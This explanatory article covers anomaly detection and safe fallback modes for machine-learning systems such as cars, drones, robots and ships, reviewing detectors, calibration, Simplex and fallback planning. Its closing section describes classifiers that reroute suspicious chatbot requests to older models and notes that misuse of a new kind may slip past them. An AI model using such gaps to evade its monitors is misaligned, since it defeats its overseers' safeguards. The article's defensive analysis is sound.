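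One problem is that the probabilities have to add up to 1 even when the object belongs to none of the classes. Softmax also ignores the overall size of the logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits of 14, 10 and 10 for one image and 4, 0 and 0 for another. The largest probability is 96.5% in both cases. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the missing information:

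E = −log Σ exp(z_k).

It is −14.04 for the first image and −4.04 for the second. Familiar images tend to produce large logits, so the second image counts as more unusual.

Other detectors measure how far a new image is from the training images. They compare features, the lists of numbers a neural network uses internally to represent images, because similar objects usually have similar features. Comparing pixels is not useful, because a small shift of the camera changes almost every pixel. The simplest distance score is the distance from the new image's features to those of the nearest training image. Using the k-th nearest image instead makes the score less sensitive to a single odd example. Sun and colleagues applied this approach to deep networks in 2022.

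The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the features f with the average μ_c of each known class:

M = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary, separately and together. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has one of 10, a difference of 5 is large for the first and unremarkable for the second. In 2021 Ren and colleagues found that this score does worse on inputs that resemble the known classes, and proposed a "relative" version that subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole.

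An ensemble measures how much the predictions of several networks differ. The developer trains the networks on the same data from different random starting points, a method Lakshminarayanan and colleagues published in 2017. The predictions should be similar where the training data determine the answer, and are more likely to differ elsewhere. If five networks put the probability of a pedestrian at 0.97, 0.98, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97, the variance is about 0.00006. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, it is about 0.10. The method multiplies the computation required by the number of networks. The networks may also share an error because they learned from the same examples, and the method can miss it.

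The remaining approach is to model the familiar data directly. A density-based detector fits a probability distribution P to the data and scores each input x by −log P(x). A reconstruction-based detector trains a network to compress and rebuild familiar inputs. Its score is the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, which should be large for inputs unlike those the network was trained on. Richter and Roy used reconstruction-based novelty detection for robot navigation in 2017.

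Most of these scores depend on the features the network has learned. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment by Dietterich and Guyer on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on six of the classes and then showed it the other four. Training had moved the known classes outward from the centre of the feature space. Most of the new images stayed near the centre, so a detector looking for points far from everything else would have missed them. Others landed among the known classes, and these features could not separate them.

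Dietterich's explanation is that a network learns only the features it needs for its task, so one that distinguishes cars from lorries need not learn what legs look like. He suggests training on as much data as possible, with added snow, rain and noise, so that the network can represent a wide range of things. It would then probably represent a new kind of vehicle differently from known ones. He adds that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

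### Far and near inputs

Researchers usually test detectors by taking a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and giving it images from other classes. One common measure is the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts by mistake when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Another is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

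Results depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones, so OpenOOD, the standard benchmark, divides its test sets into "far" and "near". According to *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), the far sets for ImageNet include nature photographs from the iNaturalist site and close-ups of textures, while the near sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, contain objects more like those in ImageNet.

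In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 21 detectors on these and other test sets, and added a harder set of their own. The table gives the best detector's result in each case, using their most accurate classifier.

| Test images | Type | Unfamiliar images accepted as familiar | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
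| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well detectors would work in practice, because a developer has to choose one detector before knowing what will turn up. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar images also raises a false alarm on one in twenty of them, which is far too many for a car that examines several images a second. However, some of the older test sets contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes, and accepting them counts as an error. This may partly explain why textures look harder than NINCO.

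The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k come from ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 images in that set and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people re-examine these using a language model and reverse image search, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because people had already mistaken these images for known classes, the test is harder than a random sample of strange objects would be. Using a larger model hardly helped, and the best result among the eight classifiers was 64.4%, from a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

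*Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) offers an explanation for why far inputs are easier to detect than near ones. A far input produces a pattern of features that matches no class, so an overall measure can pick it out. A near input activates much the same features as a known class but differs in finer details that an overall measure misses. The paper proposes an extra score for this variation within classes and recommends combining it with existing scores, because a single score that is better at detecting near inputs is usually worse at detecting far ones, and vice versa.

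Near inputs probably matter more for safety. A car's software can respond sensibly to an elephant without identifying it, but it may confidently misread a rare road sign that resembles a common one. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) also calls near inputs the most safety-relevant case. It warns that some researchers create "unfamiliar" test images by relabelling a class that was in the training data, so the score may reflect that contamination instead of the detector's quality.

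Detectors that use language can do much better on near inputs, but only if they are given the right words. A vision-language model measures how well an image matches a written description. One method, NegLabel, gives the model the names of the known classes and a second list of names of other things. It treats an image as unfamiliar if too much of the image's total similarity to these names comes from the second list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several versions of that list. With names from a general dictionary, their best model mistakenly accepted 68.9% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class reduced this to 51.3%, and using the true names of the objects in the test reduced it to 6.0%.

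So the model could distinguish most of these objects once somebody had named them. This is a problem for the argument that detection doesn't require anyone to foresee the event. A language model can list far more objects than a team of engineers could, but this brings the method closer to simulation, since both now depend on how many possibilities the developers can generate in advance.

### Detectors depend on the model they monitor

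The way developers train a network affects how well a detector works on it. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 existing versions of the same network, all trained on ImageNet by different methods. The type of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and images most similar to the training data were the hardest to detect. The pairing of detector and network explained another 21%, far more than either did alone.

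Detection of unfamiliar images improved with network accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly. Some modern training methods compress the feature space, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Several detectors did best, or nearly so, on the standard network, probably because researchers had developed them on it. A developer who retrains a model should test its detector again, even if the new model is more accurate.

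In the same experiments, maximum softmax probability distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7% when the network had classified the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when it had misclassified them. The nearest-neighbour score varied less, at 89.1% and 84.0%. Softmax probability also separated the network's correct answers from its mistakes well. It therefore reflects likely error as well as novelty, which makes it a poorer test of novelty but may still suit an operator who wants a warning of any likely error.

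An input can also be unfamiliar because the conditions have changed, even if the objects are familiar. This is called covariate shift: the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for each input, p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the examples of a blurred camera, a sensor that vibrates because its mounting has worn, and software that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives it in Fahrenheit. An alarm would be useful in all three cases, and nobody would have to anticipate the particular fault.

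Success on photographs may not carry over to other fields. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors in 264 settings on models that predict the properties of materials. Distance-based detectors performed best, but their average AUROC was only 55.3%, even with the best one chosen for each setting. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between rejecting predictions at random and rejecting exactly the worst ones.

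### Setting the threshold

A score is not an alarm until someone chooses a threshold. Conformal calibration is a way to choose it so that false alarms stay below a target rate on average. It works with any score and makes no assumption about the shape of its distribution. Suppose a developer has 199 normal examples that the model did not train on, and wants false alarms on at most 1% of normal inputs. The procedure is as follows:

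1. Calculate the anomaly score of each of the 199 examples.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of examples, α is the target rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 200 × 0.99 = 198.
4. Use the 198th smallest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds it.

When a new normal input arrives, the developer can rank its score with the other 199. If the 200 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the two highest places, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/200, or 1%. Ties can only lower this probability.

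The method needs more normal data when the target false-alarm rate is lower. With 99 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold is the largest score. With 98 examples there is no valid threshold, because k would be 99 and there are only 98 scores. A target of one false alarm in a million requires at least 999,999 examples. A fleet that records ordinary driving can collect that many, but the examples must also be comparable with future inputs.

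The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over many possible sets of calibration examples. A developer has only one set, and the threshold it produces may have a higher true rate. If the 199 examples are independent, there is about a 9% chance that the true rate is above 2%. More examples make this less likely.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many dangerous events the detector will catch. A developer could apply the same calibration to a detector that ignores the camera and assigns every image a random score. It would raise false alarms on 1% of normal images, as guaranteed, but it would also flag only 1% of images of horses. A calibrated detector's usefulness for safety depends entirely on how well its score separates unfamiliar images from normal ones.

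The guarantee also doesn't hold once normal conditions change. If all 199 examples come from summer, an ordinary winter day may set off far more alarms. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 199 frames from a few minutes of driving are, in effect, only a handful of examples.

### Watching what a robot does over time

One solution for a robot is to treat a whole attempt at a task as a single example. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) do this with a monitor called Sentinel, which checks what the robot does rather than how unusual its surroundings look.

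The method was designed for robots controlled by a diffusion policy, which is a diffusion model that learns from human demonstrations to generate movements. At each step the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out the first few before the policy predicts again, so consecutive predictions overlap. When the robot is handling a situation well, the overlapping actions should be roughly the same in both predictions. If its plan for passing an obstacle switches from left to right and back again, it is probably not handling the situation well.

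A single sample from each prediction would be misleading, because both routes round the obstacle may be perfectly good and the policy may choose between them at random. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of possible action sequences each time and measures the statistical distance D between the batches. It adds up these distances over the attempt:

η = Σ D(old prediction, new prediction).

The alarm sounds when η exceeds a threshold. The running total can reveal a robot that is slightly jittery throughout or one that suddenly changes its plan.

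A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To detect such failures, Sentinel gives a vision-language model a video of the attempt, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. In 2024, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues consider this acceptable because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate response.

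They tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks, in which robots pushed a block into position, closed a box and covered an object, and on one real task, in which a robot pushed a chair. To create unfamiliar conditions, they changed the objects' sizes or positions beyond anything in the demonstrations. The table shows results for erratic failures on the box task, in familiar and unfamiliar conditions combined, and for 20 real attempts with the chair.

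| Monitor | Box: failures caught | Box: false alarms | Chair: failures caught | Chair: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 99% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| Video model | 77% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Both together | 100% | 13% | 100% | 10% |

The video model contributed more when robots failed without behaving erratically. In tests that mostly produced such failures, the consistency check alone caught only 44% of them, while the check and the video model together caught 93%. Across all the tasks, Agia reports a detection rate of over 97%.

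The box task also shows why unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of failure. The robot still succeeded in 41% of attempts with unusual boxes, but three detectors that compared its surroundings with earlier ones flagged every one of those successes as a failure. The consistency check raised a false alarm in only about 7% of the successful attempts. Comparing surroundings worked well on the block-pushing task, though, because the unusual cases tended to be the failures.

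The chair results come from a very small sample. Catching ten failures out of ten is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of just ten successful attempts, but the conformal formula requires at least 19 for a 5% false-alarm target. With ten, the lowest possible target is about 9%. Agia and colleagues prove a bound on false alarms for the consistency check, but they say they have no guarantee of detecting failures, which would require calibrating on recordings of failures. Sentinel also detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, so it helps more with a robot that is struggling to close a box than with one about to knock over a kettle.

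### Adding a slower second opinion

Another way to handle harmless anomalies is to have a fast detector flag anomalies and a slower model decide whether they matter. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system of this kind for drones and cars.

The fast part starts by turning the scene into words. An object detector lists what the camera sees, such as "bicycle tyre on the ground", and a language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP compares this embedding e with stored embeddings eᵢ from the robot's normal experience. The simplest score is

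s = −max over i of cos(e, eᵢ),

where the cosine is close to 1 for descriptions with similar meanings. A scene unlike every stored one therefore gets a high score. The team set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores for normal scenes, leaving each scene out of the stored set while scoring it.

Detectors based on image features often miss anomalies in which every object is familiar but the combination is strange, such as a truck carrying traffic lights or a stop sign printed on a billboard. Language-based detectors can help with these. Sinha and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on simulated driving scenes based on real failures of this type. A detector using embeddings from Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms. One using the Mahalanobis score, applied to the car's own object detector, caught 40% with 13% false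 alarms. However, the language-based detectors received a correct list of the objects in each scene, so their results exclude any mistakes the object detector would have made.

Embedding the image directly, without the words, caught 86% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5% when the stored scenes included routes on which the anomalies later appeared. When the team stored only scenes from other routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because the detector reacted to unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar hazards. A company that tests a detector only in the city where it collected its data could easily miss this problem.

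After an alarm, a larger language model classifies the anomaly as dangerous or harmless. For an air taxi, a plane on a known flight path is harmless but a fighter jet may not be. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step about written scenarios of this type, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, did little better than chance. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector, and the slower model correctly let the drone land.

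On the drone's computer, listing the objects and calculating a small model's embedding took about 0.05 seconds, while a reply took an average of 3.1 seconds from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4. AESOP's planner therefore slows the drone after an alarm and keeps its escape routes open until the reply arrives. In all 500 simulated flights, the drone reached the landing area the language model had chosen. It did so in 23% of flights with a planner that did not account for the delay, and in 15% with one that looked for an escape route only after detecting danger.

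The 100% success rate depends on the assumption that the slower model replies within 1.5 seconds. At its average speed of about 2.5 metres per second, the drone would travel less than 4 metres in that time, compared with 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. The delays date from 2024 and faster models may shorten them, but a network connection can still be slow or drop out. The test also counts a flight as successful if the drone reaches the chosen area, even if that area was a poor choice.

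### Learning from alarms

An alarm can be useful even if it comes too late to change what the system does. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Operators would then get some of the feedback that otherwise comes only from accidents. If a hundred cars detect an anomaly at the same junction, engineers can look at the recordings and decide whether to retrain the model, change the map or do nothing.

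Some near misses are easy to record, such as very hard braking or passing too close to another object. Others do not show up in the log. In Dietterich's example, a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, and the car records that it kept the required distance. To recognise this as a near miss, the software must work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved. Dietterich suggests using causal models for this, but offers it as a topic for a doctoral thesis and reports no results.

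## The case for a safe fallback mode

An alarm prevents harm only if the system then does something safer. Supporters of fallback modes argue that predicting rare events matters much less if a simple, well-tested behaviour can always take over in time. A car that can stop before it reaches an obstacle doesn't need to identify it as a horse or a sofa, and its engineers don't need to have anticipated either.

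### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of the first and the features of the second.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program always sorts a list correctly, but cannot prove this for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program safely. A protective layer lets it rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and a timer limits how long it can run. When it finishes, a quick check tests whether the items are in order. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the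 list instead. The result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program, and would still be correct if a person sorting by hand took its place.

Steering and braking are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the command's possible effects. The system rejects any command that might make it unstable and accepts the rest without confirming that they are correct.

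*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) divides the design into three parts. The advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well but is too complex to verify, often because it contains a neural network. The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove that it meets the safety requirement. The switching logic selects which of the two runs the system.

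The proof for the baseline controller holds only if that controller takes over early enough. The recoverable set, which Maderbacher and colleagues call the recoverable region, contains every state from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second is outside this set because it can no longer stop, even though it is still undamaged. At each decision, the switching logic hands control to the baseline controller if the advanced controller could take the system out of the set before the next decision. The system is still inside the set at the handover, so the baseline controller can keep it safe.

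This argument applies regardless of why the advanced controller went wrong. A programming error and a bizarre response to an unfamiliar image lead to the same handover. The design's main advantage for rare events is that nobody has to foresee either one.

Sha gives the real-world example of the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal one is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft is supposed to stay within the limits where the secondary software can keep it stable.

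According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if engineers verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching mechanism, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. The last condition means that engineers must still foresee some faults. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system responds to commands, so the original design may no longer work. For example, a baseline controller verified on dry roads with four good tyres may not be able to stop a car that has just lost one.

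Maderbacher and colleagues also criticise earlier research for assuming that the baseline controller was already verified and the switching logic correct, since the safety guarantee depends on both. Verification is difficult because software usually can't calculate the recoverable set exactly. It calculates a smaller set that it can prove to be recoverable, so the system switches to the baseline controller more often than necessary.

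Their remedy is to enlarge the set of states known to be recoverable while the system is running. When the advanced controller is about to leave this set, the baseline controller takes over, and the software tries to prove that the states it just avoided are also recoverable. If it succeeds, it adds them to the set and does not interfere the next time. If it fails, it looks for a short sequence of commands that would bring the system back from those states, and adds this sequence to the baseline controller. The earlier *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the baseline controller in advance and relies on checks during operation instead.

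### How early the switch must come

A braking car shows how quickly the recoverable set shrinks. Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the baseline controller brakes at a = 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is

v²/(2a) = 400/10 = 40 metres.

If the computer and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it begins to slow down. Suppose the developer also wants to avoid stopping for a single faulty reading, so the switching logic waits for three more readings after the first alarming one. At ten readings per second this takes 0.3 seconds, or 6 metres. The total is

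40 + 10 + 6 = 56 metres.

The switch must therefore begin at least 56 metres from the obstacle. If the first alarming reading comes at 50 metres, the car has 34 metres left when the brakes take effect, and it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 34) ≈ 7.7 metres per second, or 28 km/h.

Any improvement to the detector that makes it slower lets the car travel further before it brakes. A model that needs three seconds to decide whether an anomaly is dangerous would add 60 metres to the stopping distance at this speed. At 10 metres per second, the same car needs 18 metres to stop, less than a third as much. At the original speed on a wet road that halves its braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 96 metres.

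The calculation assumes that the car knows how far away the obstacle is. If its cameras miss the horse, the switching logic will treat the road as clear and leave the advanced controller in charge. Simplex protects well against bad decisions based on accurate measurements, but many of the failures that concern developers of driverless cars begin with wrong or missing measurements.

### Keeping an escape route open

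Fallback-Safe MPC is a method for systems whose perception can fail. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone developed it at Stanford University before Sinha and others built AESOP, and described it in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). In model predictive control (MPC), a computer uses a model of the vehicle to plan a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new position.

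The method distinguishes information that depends on a neural network from information that remains reliable without it. A drone might find its position with a camera and a network but measure its speed and tilt with internal sensors. If the network fails, the drone can no longer determine its position, so a fallback that requires steering around buildings won't work.

Sinha and colleagues therefore define a recovery set more narrowly than the recoverable set in Simplex. It contains safe states in which the system can remain using only the reliable measurements, whatever disturbances occur within known limits. In symbols, X_R is a recovery set under the policy π if

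f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every permitted disturbance w,

where g(x) is what the reliable sensors measure in state x, and f gives the next state. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off satisfies this condition. It needs no camera to stay where it is.

The planner then has to keep such a set within reach. At every step it does the following:

1. It calculates a normal plan, which pursues the task using the camera.
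2. It calculates a fallback plan, which uses only the reliable sensors and must reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. Every position the drone might reach on the way, given the wind and the usual errors in its position estimate, must be safe.
3. It requires both plans to begin with the same action, and carries out that action.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone follows the rest of the stored fallback plan. Otherwise, the planner starts again.

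The shared first action matters because the drone takes it before knowing whether perception is about to fail. Whatever happens next, the rest of the fallback plan is still valid. If no first action allows both plans, the drone has to change its normal route.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it must not land. The planner kept the landing area on the near side within reach, slowed the drone down, and let it cross only after finding a plan that could reach the far side. A second planner, tested for comparison, looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed. By then no safe landing area was within reach, and the drone came down on the road. The tests gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they demonstrate the planning but not the detection of failures.

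The second part of the work deals with detection. Instead of calibrating the monitor on normal examples to limit false alarms, Sinha and colleagues calibrate it on recordings of perception failures to limit the number it misses. With m recorded failures, the probability that the monitor misses a failure is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + TV.

The developer chooses the tolerance δ. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures in operation differ statistically from the recorded ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 recorded failures and δ at 4%, the bound is 5% if conditions have not changed.

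This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on false alarms, but it requires recorded failures, which are the hardest data to get. A developer needs at least 20 of them to bring the total down to 5%, and at least a million to bring it down to one in a million. If the system meets a kind of failure that none of the recordings contain, TV could be close to 1 and the bound would be worthless. The method suits a developer who expects a particular change, such as taking an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, and can make some trial runs first.

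The team tested the whole method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from a camera. The simulator then added rain, snow or darkness. In an illustration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 runs ended off the runway. With the fallback, the aircraft braked to a stop when the monitor raised an alarm.

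After 100 calibration runs, the team carried out 900 test runs. The share of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted part of the runway. More than 80% of its stops prevented a failure, and the rest were unnecessary. The weather in the test runs came from the same distribution as in the calibration runs, which is the case the theorem covers. The method has no way to resume normal operation, so an aircraft that stops for a passing shower stays stopped until someone intervenes.

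### Preparing fallbacks during operation

In these examples, engineers chose the recovery set in advance. A drone over an unfamiliar city has to find its own landing places, and some may be dangerous in ways that no map shows. For example, an instruction to land on a flat roof is reasonable unless the roof is on fire.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FORTRESS, a system that queries its large models during normal flight and stores the answers, to avoid the delays that AESOP had to plan around.

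Engineers first write general strategies, such as landing on "empty, horizontal building roofs". A vision-language model periodically marks places in the camera image that fit these strategies, and the system stores their coordinates. Another model receives a description of the environment and lists about ten ways things could go wrong, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

The system then needs a quick way to tell whether a place is dangerous. It converts each danger on the list into an embedding e_φ, and does the same with a description of whatever the cameras see near a given point. The distance between the two is

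d = 1 − cos(e, e_φ).

FORTRESS treats the point as unsafe if this distance is below a threshold. It sets the threshold so that nearly all descriptions from earlier safe operation are farther than that from the danger. For example, a ladder and a person may each be harmless, but "person on a ladder" is close to "worker injury".

When a monitor raises an alarm, the planner searches for a path to one of the stored landing places that avoids both obstacles and unsafe points. If it finds no path, it tries another place. FORTRESS relies on a separate monitor to detect the problem.

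This approach assumes that most dangerous scenes belong to a few general types, however much their details differ. If so, nobody has to foresee the particular event. Ganai and colleagues tested the assumption with written descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes for boats and cars, and with data from a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous scenes recognised and the share of safe scenes accepted. Random guessing would score 50%.

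| Method | Boat | Car | ANYmal robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| Asking o3-mini on the spot | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking GPT-4o on the spot | 76% | 61% | 64% |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that prepared checks are more accurate than asking a slow model on the spot. That is true with the best embedding for each column of their results, but a developer has to choose one embedding before the emergency, and Qwen2 was the best for the robot but the worst for the boat. Averaged over the three columns, the best single embedding scores 86%, compared with 84% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Even the best result for the robot missed 18% of the dangerous scenes.

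The speed advantage is much clearer. Before any alarm, the drone's own computer took 5.8 seconds to find landing places and between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, to list dangers. After an alarm, a safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning the path took 1.28 seconds on average. That is quick enough for a slow drone, but a car at 20 metres per second would travel about 26 metres in that time.

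In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid dangerous areas on its way to the landing site. FORTRESS also flew a real drone to building roofs. But its vision-language model sometimes marked landing sites that were near people or cars, or too cramped to land on easily. The method also requires landing sites to stay still and gives unsafe areas a fixed radius, so it doesn't yet cover merging into moving traffic or drifting in a strong wind.

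### Holding on until a human takes over

Some fallbacks only need to work until a person can take control. Early experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest that this takes more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and on conventional merchant ships the crew may need minutes.

Under a 2024 draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, an autonomous ship that exceeds its operating limits should enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to override it at any time. The ship may not change the voyage plan without approval.

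*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to meet these requirements on a small research vessel in a Norwegian harbour. After an alarm, the software draws up to 15 short, straight routes on the camera image, all on open water. A vision-language model chooses one or has the vessel hold its position. The vessel then moves at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick. If the model's reply is invalid or doesn't arrive, the vessel holds its position.

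The model can therefore make a poor choice, but it cannot generate a dangerous manoeuvre of its own, such as steering into a quay. It is used to interpret what objects mean, which ordinary collision avoidance does not do. For example, a blue-and-white flag on a buoy warns that there may be divers in the water.

The team tested the models on 40 harbour scenes, with ten each of diving flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people judged the possible actions in each scene, and an action counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them approved of it.

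The best model, GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, chose an acceptable action in 68% of the scenes, taking the majority of three attempts. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45%, and always taking the route farthest to starboard in 50%. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap, and the team picked the best model using the same scenes on which it reports results, which biases the model's score upward. The model took about 16 seconds to reply.

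Even so, nearly a third of its choices were ones most people would not have accepted. The models were better at describing a scene than at acting on it. The best score for description was 0.87 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Almost none of the poor descriptions involved fire. Most involved diving flags and people in the water, which are small and easy to mistake for buoys.

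The team also simulated the vessel's movement in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's choices had taken the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire, ranging from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther. A vessel that kept its course ended up an average of 4.3 metres closer. Holding position leaves the distance unchanged, so the model's advantage over holding position was small in most scenes and large in a few.

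Finally, the team ran the system on the water five times, with a diving flag as the hazard. A person triggered each alarm by hand, and a slower model took about 30 seconds to choose a route. The operator then took control and docked the vessel. These runs show that the parts work together on a real vessel, but not that the system is fast enough, since a prompt operator might have taken over before the model chose a route.

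### Where a car, a spacecraft and an aircraft can wait

Christensen and colleagues note that stopping a ship to wait for help is not always possible and can make matters worse. Cars have a milder form of the same problem, so their developers can provide several levels of fallback. The mildest is to slow down, which reduces the stopping distance more than proportionally. The car can also ask a remote adviser, who might confirm that a blocked lane is passable while the car's own software continues to drive. If the car cannot continue, it can pull over or, failing that, stop in its lane.

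To pull over, a car needs working sensors, a clear space and enough time to reach it. Stopping in its lane takes little more than brakes, so the car can still do it after failures that rule out pulling over. But the lane is a worse place to stop, because the car may be hit from behind or block an ambulance.

SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the intended result a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. At level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to take over, while at level 4 the automated system must be able to reach this state without help. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use a similar definition, which also requires the vehicle to be stable and stopped. In the draft shipping code, by contrast, the "predefined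 fallback state" may involve continuing to move.

A "minimal" risk is not zero, and it depends on where the car stops. A Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over in San Francisco in 2023, and Waymo cars stopped in traffic there during a power cut in 2025.

A spacecraft is an easier case because there is rarely anything nearby to collide with, and engineers may have days to diagnose a fault. When its computer detects a serious fault, the spacecraft enters a safe mode in which it switches off non-essential instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from Earth. Waiting is a problem when a manoeuvre has a deadline. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode ten days before its only flight past Pluto in July 2015. If that had happened during the flyby, waiting would have defeated much of the mission's purpose.

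An aircraft in flight cannot simply brake to a stop. SKYbrary's *Recovery from Failure* (2024), an article from an aviation safety reference site, describes the aim as continuing operations to a safe conclusion even though a critical part has failed, sometimes at the worst possible moment. The 777's secondary software therefore has to fly the aircraft until it lands, which makes it much harder to design and verify than a controller that only applies the brakes. The simulated aircraft in the test of Fallback-Safe MPC could rely on braking because it was still on the ground.

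### Falling back to another language model

Some language-model services also fall back on a second model. When OpenAI introduced its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it redirected requests flagged by its systems as suspicious cyber activity to an older model, GPT-5.2. In September 2025, Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue with the earlier Sonnet 4, which it considered less risky, if a classifier interrupted a conversation because it might concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

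This resembles Simplex in that a monitor transfers control from a more capable system to a less capable one. Timing is less of a problem, because a chatbot can usually delay its reply for a few seconds without harm. But the older model is a large neural network that nobody has verified, and it is safer mainly because it can do less for someone with bad intentions. The trigger also responds to types of misuse that the developer has already identified, so a request that is dangerous in a new way may still go to the stronger model.

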